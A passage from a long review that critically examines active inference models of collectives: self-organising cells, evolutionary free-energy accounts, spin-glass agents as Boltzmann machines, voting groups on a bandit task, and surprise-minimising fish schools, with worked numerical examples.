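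It doesn't automatically extend to the software either. Zaghw and colleagues found that, when combining uncertain beliefs, the published equations average the logarithms of probabilities, while the reference program averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. If the higher level is 62.5% sure of arrangement X, the program passes down the prior of 0.6 calculated above, and the equations pass down about 0.63. After the member's own evidence, the probability of A is 0.33 with the program and 0.37 with the equations. The program also assigns each moment to a single pattern when it builds the hierarchy, so it would pass a 75% belief in A up as simply "A".

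They translated the program into Python and checked that the new version reproduced the old one's results on three demonstrations, including a simulated drone and a simplified game of Pong. As they point out, this verifies the translation but does not independently validate the framework.

### Cells that infer their place

In a group of agents, no single program updates everyone's beliefs, so each member needs its own expectations about the whole. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) simulated such a group of sixteen cells in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*. Each cell has its own Markov blanket and can become an internal, active or sensory cell of the group. Each type secretes a different chemical signal, which weakens with distance. The simulation contains nothing outside the group, so each cell's environment consists of the other fifteen cells.

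All the cells have the same generative model. It specifies which signal each type secretes and which signals each type should sense from other cells:

| Cell's own type | Internal signal | Active signal | Sensory signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensory | No | Yes | Yes |

Palacios and colleagues caution that the cells have beliefs only in an "as if" sense, meaning that their chemistry can be described as updating probabilities. A cell starts out uncertain of its type and infers it from the signals it senses. It then secretes the matching signal and moves to where its sensations best fit its predictions. Each step reduces its prediction errors and so its free energy. The inference is partly self-fulfilling, because a cell that infers it is active secretes the active signal and thereby becomes active.

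The group settles with one internal cell in the middle, a ring of active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. The model doesn't specify how many cells of each type there should be or where they should go. Palacios and colleagues call both features emergent, which is fair, but the rings follow quite directly from the table once signals fade with distance. Similarly, cooks and diners in a restaurant each deal with their own group and with the waiters, who deal with everyone, so the waiters would end up between the cooks and the diners even if nobody had drawn a floor plan.

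Taken literally, the equations make the internal cell expect an internal signal from other cells, but once the roles are settled no other cell secretes one, so some prediction error remains in the final pattern. Palacios and colleagues describe this pattern as the best fit for the cells together, but the internal cell would have a lower free energy if it had an internal neighbour. Ramstead and colleagues claim that the individual and collective minima coincide for cells with a shared model, but that seems to be only approximately true here.

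The group's blanket is also less complete than the rings make it look. There is nothing outside the group for the sensory cells to sense, so the simulation doesn't test whether the group as a whole can infer or act on anything. The signals fade but don't quite reach zero, so the internal cell is only approximately insulated from the outer ring. The table is also stricter than the usual definition of a blanket, which lets sensory states influence internal ones directly.

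### What happens when the priors change

Palacios and colleagues report that small random changes to the cells' starting positions and states did not change the final arrangement. When they changed how quickly the signals fade or how readily the cells move, the cells ended up in different places, and sometimes there was more than one internal cell. They count both as changes to the priors. But the rate at which a signal fades is also a physical property of the medium, and neither change affects the table of expected signals. They don't report a run with a different table, or with tables that differ between cells, so the simulations don't show how much the cells' expectations can differ before the group fails to form.

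Palacios and colleagues say that cells may also never form a bounded group if they start too far from their final arrangement. Their simulations cover only the last stage of self-organisation, when the cells are already near that arrangement. The researchers describe the priors as "carefully crafted" and add that suitable ones get harder to find as the system grows.

They also ran a larger version, with sixteen groups of sixteen cells. Each cell had beliefs about its own role in its group and about the group's role in a larger whole, with the same table at both levels. To save computing time, they simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like it on average. The cells began to take on distinct local roles after the first time step, but they took much longer to agree on their group's role, and some were uncertain until the last step. The group eventually became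 an active member of the larger whole, and the system's free energy fell during this process.

### Does the higher level do any work?

The group's role in this larger simulation is just the average of its cells' beliefs about that role, although Palacios and colleagues say it appears to constrain what the cells expect. The group level has no state like "morning rush", which has a value of its own and sets a prior for the level below. All sixteen cells also sense the same signal from the other groups and interpret it with the same table, so their eventual agreement is close to built in. The modellers also decided in advance that there would be two levels, which cells would belong to which group, and how the levels would be coupled.

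The average can still influence individual cells. Suppose fifteen cells are 95% sure that their group is active and the sixteenth is only 40% sure. The group's average is about 92%, and the sixteenth cell senses a signal based on that average. It will probably become convinced that the group is active, like the member that accepted role A against its own evidence. The signal does influence the cell, which might have reached a different conclusion without the others. But that influence comes from the other cells and doesn't require a higher-level agent that makes inferences.

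Palacios and colleagues propose testing this more directly by blocking the formation of the higher-level blanket and comparing the free energy with and without it, but they left the experiment for later work. With the blanket blocked, cells that kept their beliefs about the larger whole would probably have higher free energy simply because those expectations went unmet. If the modellers removed those beliefs as well, the two free energies would come from different models and different sensations. An outcome measured in both conditions, such as how well the cells recover from damage, would be easier to interpret.

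### Natural selection as the source of the priors

Palacios and colleagues assume that the cells' priors come from natural selection, which Ramstead and colleagues had already described as a free-energy-minimizing process in *Answering Schrödinger's question*. *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics* (Friston, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) works this idea out mathematically by coupling a fast process, the life of an organism, to a slow one, the change in genotypes over generations. An organism's genotype and the conditions in which it starts life set its generative model. Its life then provides evidence for or against that model, and selection favours the models with more evidence.

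The coupling depends on the action, or total surprise, of a whole life course. Friston and colleagues identify fitness with negative action. They then assume that, at an evolutionary steady state,

−ln p(genotype | rest of the population) = action of the organism's life course

Suppose two genotypes in the same circumstances lead to life courses with actions of 3 and 5. The genotype with the lower action is then e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Any change in the genotype that lowers the action also makes the genotype more probable, so the fast and slow processes agree. This follows from the assumption that the slow quantity equals the total of the fast one.

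Friston and colleagues call the assumption plausible and consistent with Darwinian evolution, but say they didn't examine when it holds. They don't run any simulations. They describe their account of the fast process as "almost tautological", because it amounts to saying that departures from an organism's most likely development are unlikely.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the theory with bacteria exposed to a new antibiotic. An intact cell wall is highly probable under a bacterium's model, so damage from the drug is very surprising. Over many generations, selection can shift the model towards higher levels of an enzyme that breaks the drug down. The bacteria then return to low surprise under the changed model. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this redescribes a familiar mechanism of resistance. They consider the redescription useful because a researcher can propose a specific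 formula for surprise and derive predictions about both the life of one bacterium and the evolution of the culture.

Much then depends on which lives count as unsurprising. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so if surprise measured only departures from good health, a successful salmon would have a very surprising life. Friston and colleagues avoid this problem by making the formula favour lives that include opportunities to reproduce, with good health as only one part. This is reasonable biology, but it makes counterexamples hard to find, because a modeller can revise the formula until whatever successful organisms do counts as unsurprising.

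The assumption also rules out some conflicts between organisms. Suppose the genotypes of a predator and its prey determine which bank of a river each feeds on, left or right. The predator does better when they are on the same bank, and the prey does better when they are on different banks. If the equation holds for the predator, "both left" must be more probable than "predator right, prey left". If it holds for the prey, "predator right, prey left" must be more probable than "both right". By the same reasoning, "both right" must be more probable than "predator left, prey right", which must be more probable than "both left". No set of probabilities can satisfy all four requirements, so the equation can't hold for both species. Friston and colleagues do allow for species that chase each other endlessly through evolution, but in their account the chase circulates on a single probability landscape,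 which this predator and prey can't share.

In other cases, selection at two levels pulls in opposite directions. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to most of his offspring, often 90% or more, instead of the usual half, but males with two copies are often sterile or die before birth. Suppose a similar variant reaches 90% of the offspring of males with one copy and half the offspring of females with one copy. While it is rare, it multiplies by 1.4 each generation, or by 1.12 if it also costs every carrier 20% of its offspring. Selection among copies of the chromosome can therefore spread the variant even though selection among mice opposes it. Cancer is similar, because cells that divide faster take over a tissue even when this kills the body.

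The spread of this variant is hard to reconcile with the assumed equation if the organism is the mouse, because the variant becomes more common, multiplying by 1.12 in each generation, while each mouse that carries it leaves 0.8 times the usual number of offspring. The equation might hold if the variant itself were the agent and its life course included getting into more sperm. Friston and colleagues say that their account could apply to selection at several scales, but the equation would then need a separate justification at each scale, and fitness at one scale need not rise with fitness at another.

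## Spins that infer: an exact match between members and group

In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) derived a group's behaviour from its members' generative models instead of assuming a link between levels. They started from a model of a magnet that physicists already understood, in which each atom has a spin that points up or down and neighbouring spins influence each other. It is called an Ising model when all the influences are equally strong and a spin glass when they vary. Heins and colleagues replaced the atoms with active inference agents and asked whether the group was then an agent too.

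### What each agent believes and does

An agent's spin σ is +1 (up) or −1 (down). The agent observes its neighbours' spins but not its own. Its generative model contains one hidden state z, also +1 or −1, which can be thought of as the average spin of the neighbourhood. The prior and the likelihood are

P(z) = exp(ζz) / (2 cosh ζ)

P(σ_j | z) = exp(γσ_j z) / (2 cosh γ)

Here ζ is the agent's bias towards up, and γ is the precision it assigns to a neighbour's spin as evidence about z. With ζ = 0 and γ = 0.5, the agent starts undecided and expects each neighbour's spin to match z with probability 0.73. It also assumes that its neighbours' spins are independent of each other given z.

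By Bayes' rule, each up neighbour multiplies the agent's odds for "up" by e^(2γ), which is about 2.7 here, and each down neighbour divides them by the same amount. If Δ is the number of up neighbours minus the number of down neighbours, then

P(z = +1 | neighbours) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

Two up neighbours give odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. One up and one down leave the agent at 0.5.

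The agent then draws its own spin at random from this belief. If it is 88% sure of "up", it turns up 88% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. Heins and colleagues derive it by giving the agent a preference for a signal of success, which it expects to see only if its spin matches z.

That derivation is approximate. It assumes the agent's preference for success is infinitely strong, so the agent would always pick the likelier state unless another parameter made its choices correspondingly noisy. The derivation sets this parameter so that the S-shaped curve relating belief to action is nearly straight. With the setting that fits best near even odds, a belief of 0.88 gives an up spin only about 82% of the time. If the agent instead took success as given and used Bayes' rule to infer its own action, its choice probabilities would match its belief exactly. The results below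 hold for any agents that sample from their beliefs, whatever the reason.

### From three beliefs to one distribution

Now let three such agents observe one another, and let one agent, picked at random, update at each step. Physicists give each configuration of spins an energy

E = −γ Σ σ_i σ_j − ζ Σ σ_i

where the first sum counts each connected pair once. With γ = 0.5 and ζ = 0, a pair that agrees contributes −0.5 and a pair that disagrees contributes +0.5. In the long run, the group visits each configuration with a probability proportional to exp(−E), which is called the Boltzmann distribution.

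| Configuration | How many | Energy | Probability of each | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three alike | 2 | −1.5 | 35.6% | 71% |
| Two against one | 6 | 0.5 | 4.8% | 29% |

These probabilities are stable because the group moves equally often in each direction between two configurations that differ in one spin. For example, all the spins are up 35.6% of the time, a particular agent gets its turn a third of the time, and that agent turns down with probability 0.12, so this move makes up 1.4% of all updates. The reverse move starts from a configuration with probability 4.8%. The agent again gets its turn a third of the time and turns back up with probability 0.88, which also comes to 1.4%. Physicists call this equality detailed balance.

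The same argument works for any number of agents. Turning one agent from down to up lowers the energy by 2(ζ + γΔ), so the Boltzmann distribution makes the new configuration exp(2(ζ + γΔ)) times as probable as the old one. That ratio equals the agent's own odds for "up", so each move and its reverse balance. The agents follow Glauber dynamics, a procedure from 1963 that physicists use to simulate magnets.

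An agent can also give different precisions to different neighbours. The group is then a Boltzmann machine, a neural network whose units switch on and off at random, influenced by weighted connections. Heins and colleagues set each weight to 2γ and each unit's bias to 2ζ. Those values fit their formula for updating one unit, but the correct values in their energy function are γ and ζ when spins are ±1. Using the doubled values in the energy function would make the three agents unanimous 95% of the time instead of 71%.

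### What the group infers

A Boltzmann machine makes inferences when someone fixes some of its units as data and lets the others run. The free units then sample from their posterior distribution given the data. If we hold one of the three spins up, the other two are both up 71% of the time, and each of the remaining three combinations occurs about 10% of the time. Each free spin is therefore up 81% of the time, which is the correct conditional probability under the group's model.

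The 81% is how often a free agent's spin is up over a long run. No agent calculates it, since a free agent's belief is 0.88 when the other free spin is up and 0.5 when it is down. The group holds a single guess at any moment, so an observer has to count guesses over time to recover a probability. *Neural Dynamics as Sampling* (Buesing, Bill and colleagues, 2011) interprets the random firing of networks of neurons in a similar way. The naming game, in which agents negotiate shared words, is another example of inference by sampling.

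The counting can take a long time. With γ = 2, an agent disagrees with a unanimous group about once in 3,000 updates, and the group changes sides about once in 9,000. An observer watching for 1,000 updates would probably see the group on only one side and wrongly conclude that the agents were biased. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, note that in games where players gain by matching their neighbours, the time to reach the long-run distribution can grow exponentially as choices become less noisy.

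The group's hidden variables are its members' own spins. They don't include the z in each agent's model, which corresponds to nothing in the system. For the group to infer something about the weather, someone would have to connect one spin to a barometer, let another stand for rain, and set the precisions accordingly, since these agents don't learn them.

In free-energy terms, the group perceives but does not act. Over many runs from the same start, the distribution of the free spins moves closer to the posterior, which lowers the group's free energy, but the group can't change the surprise of the fixed spins. Heins and colleagues therefore call the group a passive agent that only estimates hidden states, which they say conflicts with the claim that systems consist of active inference agents "all the way down". Heins is less careful in his 2026 paper on fish schools, where he lists the spin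 result among studies of the collective as "an emergent active inference agent".

The stronger the general claim is, the more this result counts against it. De Vries concludes that a collective that meets his three conditions behaves as an active inference agent "without introducing any new principle". The spins interact only through what they show each other, update their beliefs instantly and have a steady state, so they seem to meet the conditions, at least loosely. A defender could fairly reply that a group sealed off from the world has no chance to act. But even if some spins were connected to motors, someone would still have to show that the group's movements lower its expected free energy.

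### Why influence has to be mutual

The proof depends on every agent's odds coming from the same energy function, which game theorists call a common potential. We can treat the agents as players by giving agent i a payoff of σ_i times (ζ_i + Σ γ_ij σ_j), where γ_ij is the precision that i gives to j's spin. When one agent alone changes its spin, its gain in payoff equals the fall in the group's energy, so the energy function captures every agent's incentives even though each agent considers only its own payoff.

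Many games have no common potential. Auletta and colleagues give a test based on circuits in which two players alternately change their choices and then change them back. A common potential exists only if, in every such circuit, the two players' gains from their own moves sum to zero. Auletta and colleagues also note that when players make noisy choices of this kind one at a time, detailed balance holds if and only if there is a common potential.

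Suppose agent A gives precision a to B's spin, B gives precision b to A's, and both spins start out pointing up. A turns down and loses 2a, then B follows and gains 2b. They turn back up in the same order, with the same loss and gain. The total change is 4(b − a), which is zero only if a = b. This is why Heins and colleagues require any two agents to give each other's spins equal precision. They point out that real organisms often break detailed balance and that people may well differ in how reliable they find each other.

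A younger child who copies an older sibling, while the sibling tries to be different, is an extreme violation of this condition. Let a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four configurations. A Boltzmann machine fitted to those frequencies would have no coupling, as if the siblings ignored each other. But the pair tends to cycle through the configurations in one direction. The step from "both up" to "only the child up" makes up 9.1% of updates, and the reverse step only 3.4%. The fitted machine would make the two steps equally common, so it would fail the commuting test.

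*Dynamics of asymmetric kinetic Ising systems revisited* (2013) explains that spins that all update at once still have a steady state when their couplings are unequal, but that its form is not known in advance. A group whose members influence each other unequally may therefore still have a group-level model, but we can't read it directly from the members' models as we can when they influence each other equally.

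Agents can also share a potential without sharing interests, and even the prisoner's dilemma can have one. Members who update more often don't gain extra influence. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) points out that the long-run distribution doesn't depend on how likely each player is to be picked to update, provided they move one at a time. If one of the three agents updated ten times as often as the others, the group would still be unanimous 71% of the time.

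### Why the agents have to take turns

If all three agents update at once, each responding to the spins from the previous step, a unanimous group is unanimous again at the next step with probability 0.69. A split group becomes unanimous with probability 0.25, because the two agents in the majority each see one spin up and one down and choose at random. In the long run the group is unanimous only 44% of the time, although no agent's model or choice rule has changed.

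Agents who move at the same time can fail to coordinate, like two people in a corridor who step aside in the same direction. Auletta and colleagues find that when two agents try to match each other and move at the same time, all four configurations are equally common, however strongly the agents respond to each other. If two agents with γ = 0.5 took turns instead, they would agree 73% of the time.

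When all the spins update together, the model keeps detailed balance but has a different energy function, with terms that are no longer simple products of pairs of spins. Heins and colleagues conclude that agents who each act to lower the original energy may fail to lower it as a group, depending on when they update. Treating each agent's current spin and next spin as separate variables recovers the original kind of model, so that three agents make a Boltzmann machine with six units.

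Auletta and colleagues prove that the average gap between the numbers choosing each option is the same under both schedules if the network divides into two sets, with links only between the sets. A square grid divides this way, like the colours of a chessboard, but a triangle does not. A researcher who recorded only that average on a grid could not tell which energy function the group was sampling from.

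### Changes to the agents themselves

The match also depends on each agent having the right generative model. Heins and colleagues mention that it would break if each neighbour had its own hidden state, or if the model did not assume that neighbours are independent given z. In either case, the agent's belief may no longer be the simple function of Δ that the proof uses.

The independence assumption is false in the three-agent group, because any two neighbours of an agent also influence each other. Under its own model, an agent expects its neighbours to agree 61% of the time, but they agree 81% of the time. An agent that learned this would have reason to treat two agreeing neighbours as weaker evidence than two independent ones, and the group would then sample from a different distribution. Giving each member a more accurate model could therefore break the match between members and group.

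*Kinetic Ising Models with Self-interaction* (2019) reports that, on a square grid, letting agents respond to their own previous spins breaks detailed balance even if they take turns. The resulting energy function includes interactions among more than two spins and between spins that are not neighbours. Few real groups would avoid this problem, because remembering one's last choice is an ordinary ability.

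The match also requires agents to sometimes choose the state they believe is less likely, which looks like a mistake. If each agent always picked the state it thought more likely, and tossed a coin when undecided, the three would soon agree and never change again. The group would stop sampling, and its states would no longer occur with the correct frequencies.

### What the match leaves open

The long-run distribution gives how often the group visits each configuration, but not how well its members do there. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) analyzes the players' expected total payoff separately, game by game.

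Each agent's beliefs are exact, so its free energy is its surprise at its neighbours' spins. With γ = 0.5 and no bias, the three agents' free energies sum to 3.6 when all their spins agree and 4.4 when they are split. The sum is lowest when the agents agree, but the group is split 29% of the time. When an agent changes its spin, it immediately changes only its neighbours' free energies, because it doesn't observe its own spin.

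In this group, the more probable configurations at least have the lower sum, but opposite biases can reverse that. For example, two agents might observe each other with γ = 0.5, where A has a bias of 0.8 towards up and B has an equal bias towards down. Their influence is mutual and they take turns, so they still match a Boltzmann machine exactly.

| A | B | Share of time | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Sum |
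|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | 47% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| Up | Up | 26% | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.49 |
| Down | Down | 26% | 1.06 | 0.43 | 1.49 |
| Down | Up | 2% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

The configuration the pair visits most often has the highest summed free energy, and the one it visits least often has the lowest. A expects to see up spins and B expects to see down spins, but each tends to show the other the opposite of what it expects. Any single change that makes the configuration more probable under the group's model raises the summed free energy, so the two levels conflict at every step.

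These figures leave out each agent's preference for success, because the system never produces the signal that the agents prefer. If we instead score each agent by the probability it assigns to having picked the wrong spin, the configuration in the last row is the worst, with a sum of 1.86, and the others all score about 0.71.

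## A voting group at a slot-machine task: fitting the group's own model

Heins and colleagues could match the spins exactly to a group-level model because physicists already had a formula for the whole system. Most groups have no such formula, so Waade and colleagues treat a group as a psychologist treats a participant in an experiment. They record what the group observes and does, then estimate which model best explains that behaviour.

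### The group and its task

The task is a multi-armed bandit, a standard test of decision-making named after the slot machine. The player repeatedly picks one of three arms and gets one of two outcomes, which we call a win and a loss. One arm wins with probability 0.8, and the other two each win with probability 0.2.

The player is a group of agents. A sensory agent passes a copy of each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents. Each internal agent votes for an arm, and an active agent turns the votes into a single choice. Only the internal agents use active inference, while the sensory and active agents follow fixed rules. In the basic version, the active agent picks each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes.

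Each internal agent has the same generative model as a lone player. It knows how often each arm wins and has nothing to learn, so its expected free energy depends only on how well each arm should satisfy its preferences. The model treats the agent's own vote as the choice of arm, so when a ballot for a different arm is drawn from the hat, the agent attributes the outcome to the wrong arm.

This mistake is harmless because the agents never revise their model and can reach any arm from any other. As Waade and colleagues describe the model, the last outcome shouldn't affect the next vote, so the group should choose the same way even if the sensory agent passed on random noise. This group doesn't need to infer anything from its observations in order to act, unlike the spin group, which could infer but not act.

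### Estimating precision from choices

Waade and colleagues estimate one number for the group, its action precision, written α. An agent first works out a probability for each action from the expected free energies. It then raises each probability to the power α and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the first step gives 90% to the best arm and 5% to each of the others:

| Action precision α | Best arm | Each other arm |
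|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 16% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 99.998% | 0.001% |

At α = 1 the agent matches its probabilities, as the spins did. At lower values it chooses more randomly, and at higher values it almost always picks the arm it thinks best.

Estimating α reverses this calculation. If about two thirds of the choices are the best arm, those choices are most probable when α is near 0.5. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which was designed partly for comparing clinical populations. Given a prior for α and a subject's observations and actions, it returns a posterior for α. For the group, the observations are the outcomes that reach the sensory agent, and the actions are the arms that the active agent plays. The votes are not part of the input. The rest of the group's model, including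 a preference for wins, is copied from the standard model for the members.

Before studying groups, Waade and colleagues simulated single agents with known precisions between 0 and 2 and checked whether the method could recover them. It worked well up to 1, but for higher values the estimates were often near 2 or 4, whatever the true value was. In the example above, an agent with α = 0.5 picks a worse arm about 32 times in 100 choices. Agents with α = 2 and α = 4 each do so less than once on average, so their records will usually look the same.

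A record with no mistakes rules out low values of precision. Beyond that, the estimate depends on the prior, which was the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. If the data rule out everything below 1.5, the median of what remains is about 3.7. An estimate near 4 therefore means only that the agent was too consistent for its precision to be measured.

The scale of α is also partly a convention, because the model has a second precision that applies to whole plans, which Waade and colleagues fixed at 16. They note that the two precisions have similar effects on behaviour when an agent has no habits. The group's α is therefore comparable with a member's only because both models use the same precision for plans.

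### Identical and mixed members

In the first experiment, all the internal agents had the same precision, and the estimate for the group matched it, as Waade and colleagues expected. This confirms that the estimation works, but the match follows from the voting rule. The group draws one ballot at random, so its choice probabilities are the average of its members' probabilities. If the members are identical, that average equals each member's probabilities, whether there are 4 members or 100.

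In the second experiment, the members' precisions varied around a chosen mean. The group's precision rose with that mean, but less than proportionally. Waade and colleagues suggest that this happened because their method of generating the precisions put more members below the mean than above it, and because differences between high precisions have little effect on behaviour.

The second reason alone can pull the group's precision below its members' mean. Two members with precisions of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5. The first votes for the best arm 33% of the time and the second 90%, so the group picks it about 62% of the time. A single agent with a precision of 0.40 would pick it equally often. Raising a member's precision from 0 to 0.5 adds 35 percentage points to its chance of voting for the best arm, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 22, so a very decisive member can't fully make up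 for a very indecisive one.

Waade and colleagues call the group's model an unweighted average of its members' models. This is exact for the probabilities of choosing each arm but only approximate for the precisions. Larger groups also gave more consistent estimates, because the spread of members around the same mean varies less between groups of a hundred than between groups of four.

### What majority voting does

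In the third experiment, Waade and colleagues changed only the active agent, which now always played the arm with the most votes. The group's precision rose much more steeply with its members' precision, and the rise was steeper in larger groups. The estimates soon clustered around 4, where the method can no longer distinguish one precision from another.

A choice between two options shows why. If each member independently picks the better option with probability 0.6, a majority vote picks it about 68% of the time in a group of 5 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. A single-agent model fitted to the group's choices would have a precision 1.9 times each member's for the group of 5 and more than nine times for the group of 101. If each group instead followed one ballot drawn at random, both would pick the better option 60% of the time.

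The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, if voters are independent and each has the same probability above one half of being right, the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows and approaches one. If each voter's probability is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

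So majority voting amplifies whatever the members lean towards, right or wrong. In the simulation they all lean the right way because Waade and colleagues gave them accurate beliefs about the arms. A group whose members were all sure of the wrong arm would also get a high estimate of α if the fitted model included their mistaken belief.

The independence condition is also easy to violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence. In this group, every internal agent depends on the same sensory agent. That makes no difference while nobody is learning, but if the members had to learn how often each arm wins, a run of bad luck on the best arm could mislead them all.

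Suppose the shared evidence is good 80% of the time and misleading the other 20%. Each member has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is good and a 20% chance when it is misleading. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall, and a majority vote among 5 members is still right about 68% of the time. But a majority vote among 101 members is now right only 80% of the time, and adding more voters would not help, because the majority is already nearly always right with good evidence and nearly always wrong with misleading evidence.

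### When the members want different things

In the fourth experiment, the members again had their ballots drawn from a hat, but some preferred wins and others preferred losses, to different degrees. The group's estimated precision fell sharply, which Waade and colleagues attribute to conflicting votes. Larger groups were again more consistent, because their opposing preferences were more likely to balance.

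This can happen even when the members are not indecisive. In a group split equally between members who prefer wins and members who prefer losses, all with α = 1, the first half votes as in the table, with 90% for the best arm. The attractions are reversed for the second half, so each of its members votes for the best arm about 3% of the time and for each of the others about 49% of the time. The group then plays the best arm 46% of the time and each of the others 27%. A single agent that preferred wins would behave this way if its precision were 0.19.

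From outside, the group looks like an indecisive agent that mildly favours winning, though no member fits this description. The divided group and this agent have identical choice probabilities, which don't depend on past outcomes in this task, so a longer record wouldn't help distinguish them.

A different task could distinguish the hesitant agent from the divided group. If we removed one of the two worse arms, the hesitant agent would choose between the remaining arms in the same ratio as before and play the better one 63% of the time. The divided group would play it 50% of the time, because the members who prefer losses would no longer split their votes between two arms. Waade and colleagues say that researchers can design environments to distinguish models this way, although they did not do so here.

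They also did not combine opposed preferences with majority voting. In a group of 100 with 50 members in each camp, the best arm would collect about 46 votes and the others about 27 each, so it would win almost every time. The same members would then look like a very decisive agent. The next table shows the effect on members as the average surprise of the outcomes under their preferences, assuming that each member expects its preferred outcome with probability 0.95. The last column uses a group-level model that prefers wins to the same degree.

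| Voting rule | Best arm played | Member who prefers wins | Member who prefers losses | Sum of the two | Group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot drawn from a hat | 46% | 1.59 | 1.46 | 3.05 | 1.59 |
| Most votes wins | Almost always | 0.64 | 2.41 | 3.05 | 0.64 |

Changing the rule lowers the group-level agent's surprise by more than half but leaves the sum unchanged. No voting rule could change the sum, because every outcome pleases one camp exactly as much as it displeases the other. As in the heated room, the group-level figures are those of whichever side the fitted model resembles.

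With 60 members who prefer losses and 40 who prefer wins, the levels would conflict. The group would still usually choose the best arm, with about 38 votes against 31 for each of the others, because the larger camp would split its votes. Each win would lower the surprise of the group-level agent but raise the members' summed surprise.

Waade and colleagues note that the free energies of separate members add up to a joint free energy, and that a group whose members all fulfil their preferences should act as if it fulfilled its own. They leave open whether free energy under the group's own model corresponds to that sum. In these examples, the two differ as soon as no outcome can satisfy everyone.

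### What the method requires

The method requires a clear record of what the group observes and does, a plausible form for its model, and behaviour that changes with the model. Waade and colleagues met the first requirement by building the Markov blanket by hand, assigning one agent to sense and another to act. They say earlier simulations of ants and fish lack such a clear division between inside and boundary. They suggest fitting a model to a fish school as if it were one fish, but admit it is not obvious what would count as the school's active state.

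The group also works on the same timescale as its members, since each round of votes produces one group choice. It therefore lacks the separation of timescales that de Vries requires of a collective agent. A model can still be fitted to the group because the active agent reduces the votes to a single choice. This means the experiments provide no evidence about whether a slower group-level agent would emerge from members that interact freely.

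Waade and colleagues fitted only one form of model, chosen because it suits the task. They acknowledge that there are infinitely many others, and that different models can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent with no preference between wins and losses would choose as randomly as one with a precision near zero. Because the fitted model always includes a preference for wins, the agent's lack of preference would show up as low precision.

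They also warn that a group may have no suitable model of its environment. Condorcet also gave an old example of this in majority voting. Suppose three members rank three arms as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. In votes between pairs, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. No fixed ranking could produce all three choices. A model with one fixed value for each arm would fit best with all three values equal, so the group would appear to choose at random even though each of its choices is perfectly predictable.

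## Flocks and fish schools: collective motion as inference

The voting group had one member that sensed and another that acted, so it was clear what the group observed and what it did. A school of fish has no such division of labour. Biologists still say that schools sense gradients and that swarms make decisions, usually because the group does better at some task as it grows. Researchers have recently used several simulations to try to give this language a precise meaning, but they disagree about which level does the inferring.

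### How an expected distance becomes a force

Modellers have mostly treated animals in groups as particles that push and pull one another. A typical particle moves away from neighbours that are very close, moves towards those further off, and turns to match their heading. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, replaced these forces with a generative model. Each simulated fish tracks x, the average distance to the neighbours it can see, and expects x to return to a set value η:

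dx/dt = −α (x − η) + noise

The fish senses noisy values of this distance and its rate of change, y and y′, and holds beliefs μ and μ′ about the true values. Its free energy is again a precision-weighted sum of squared prediction errors. Some errors are differences between what the fish senses and what it believes, such as y′ − μ′. Others are differences between its beliefs and its model's predictions, such as μ′ + α(μ − η), which is zero when the fish believes the distance is changing at the rate its model predicts.

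A fish acts by changing its heading, v. Turning doesn't change the distance at once, only how fast the distance grows or shrinks, so the error in the rate is the only one that drives action directly. Following the free energy downhill gives

dv/dt = π (y′ − μ′) u

where π is the precision the fish gives to the sensed rate, and u is the average of the unit vectors pointing from the fish to its neighbours. If the distance is growing faster than the fish expects, or shrinking more slowly, the error is positive and the fish turns towards its neighbours. If the error is negative, it turns away.

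The table shows this for a simplified fish that senses its distance exactly and expects the rate its model gives, using the simulations' default values of η = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Distance | Expected rate | Sensed rate | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | Turns towards neighbours |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Turns away |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps its course |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | Turns away |

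As long as distances hold steady, attraction changes to repulsion at η, as it would in a particle model with two zones. In the second row, the fish is further from its neighbours than it expects to be, but it turns away because it is approaching them too quickly. The fish in the simulations compromise between their model and their senses. At a steady distance of 3, the beliefs with the lowest free energy under the default settings include an expected rate of about −0.3 instead of −1, so the pull towards the neighbours is weaker than in the table.

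The model has no separate rule for matching headings. The neighbours' velocities enter through y′, since two fish on parallel courses at the same speed stay the same distance apart, while diverging courses produce an error. Heins and colleagues note that experiments on two species of fish also found no explicit alignment force. They can still derive one if each fish models the cosine of the angle between its heading and its neighbours' headings, and expects a value of 1. The fish then turns towards its neighbours' average heading with a strength of one minus the observed cosine. With one neighbour, the turning rate is 1 at a right angle but only about 0.07 at 30 degrees. A force of constant strength would give 1 and 0.5, so the derived rule hardly corrects small differences in heading.

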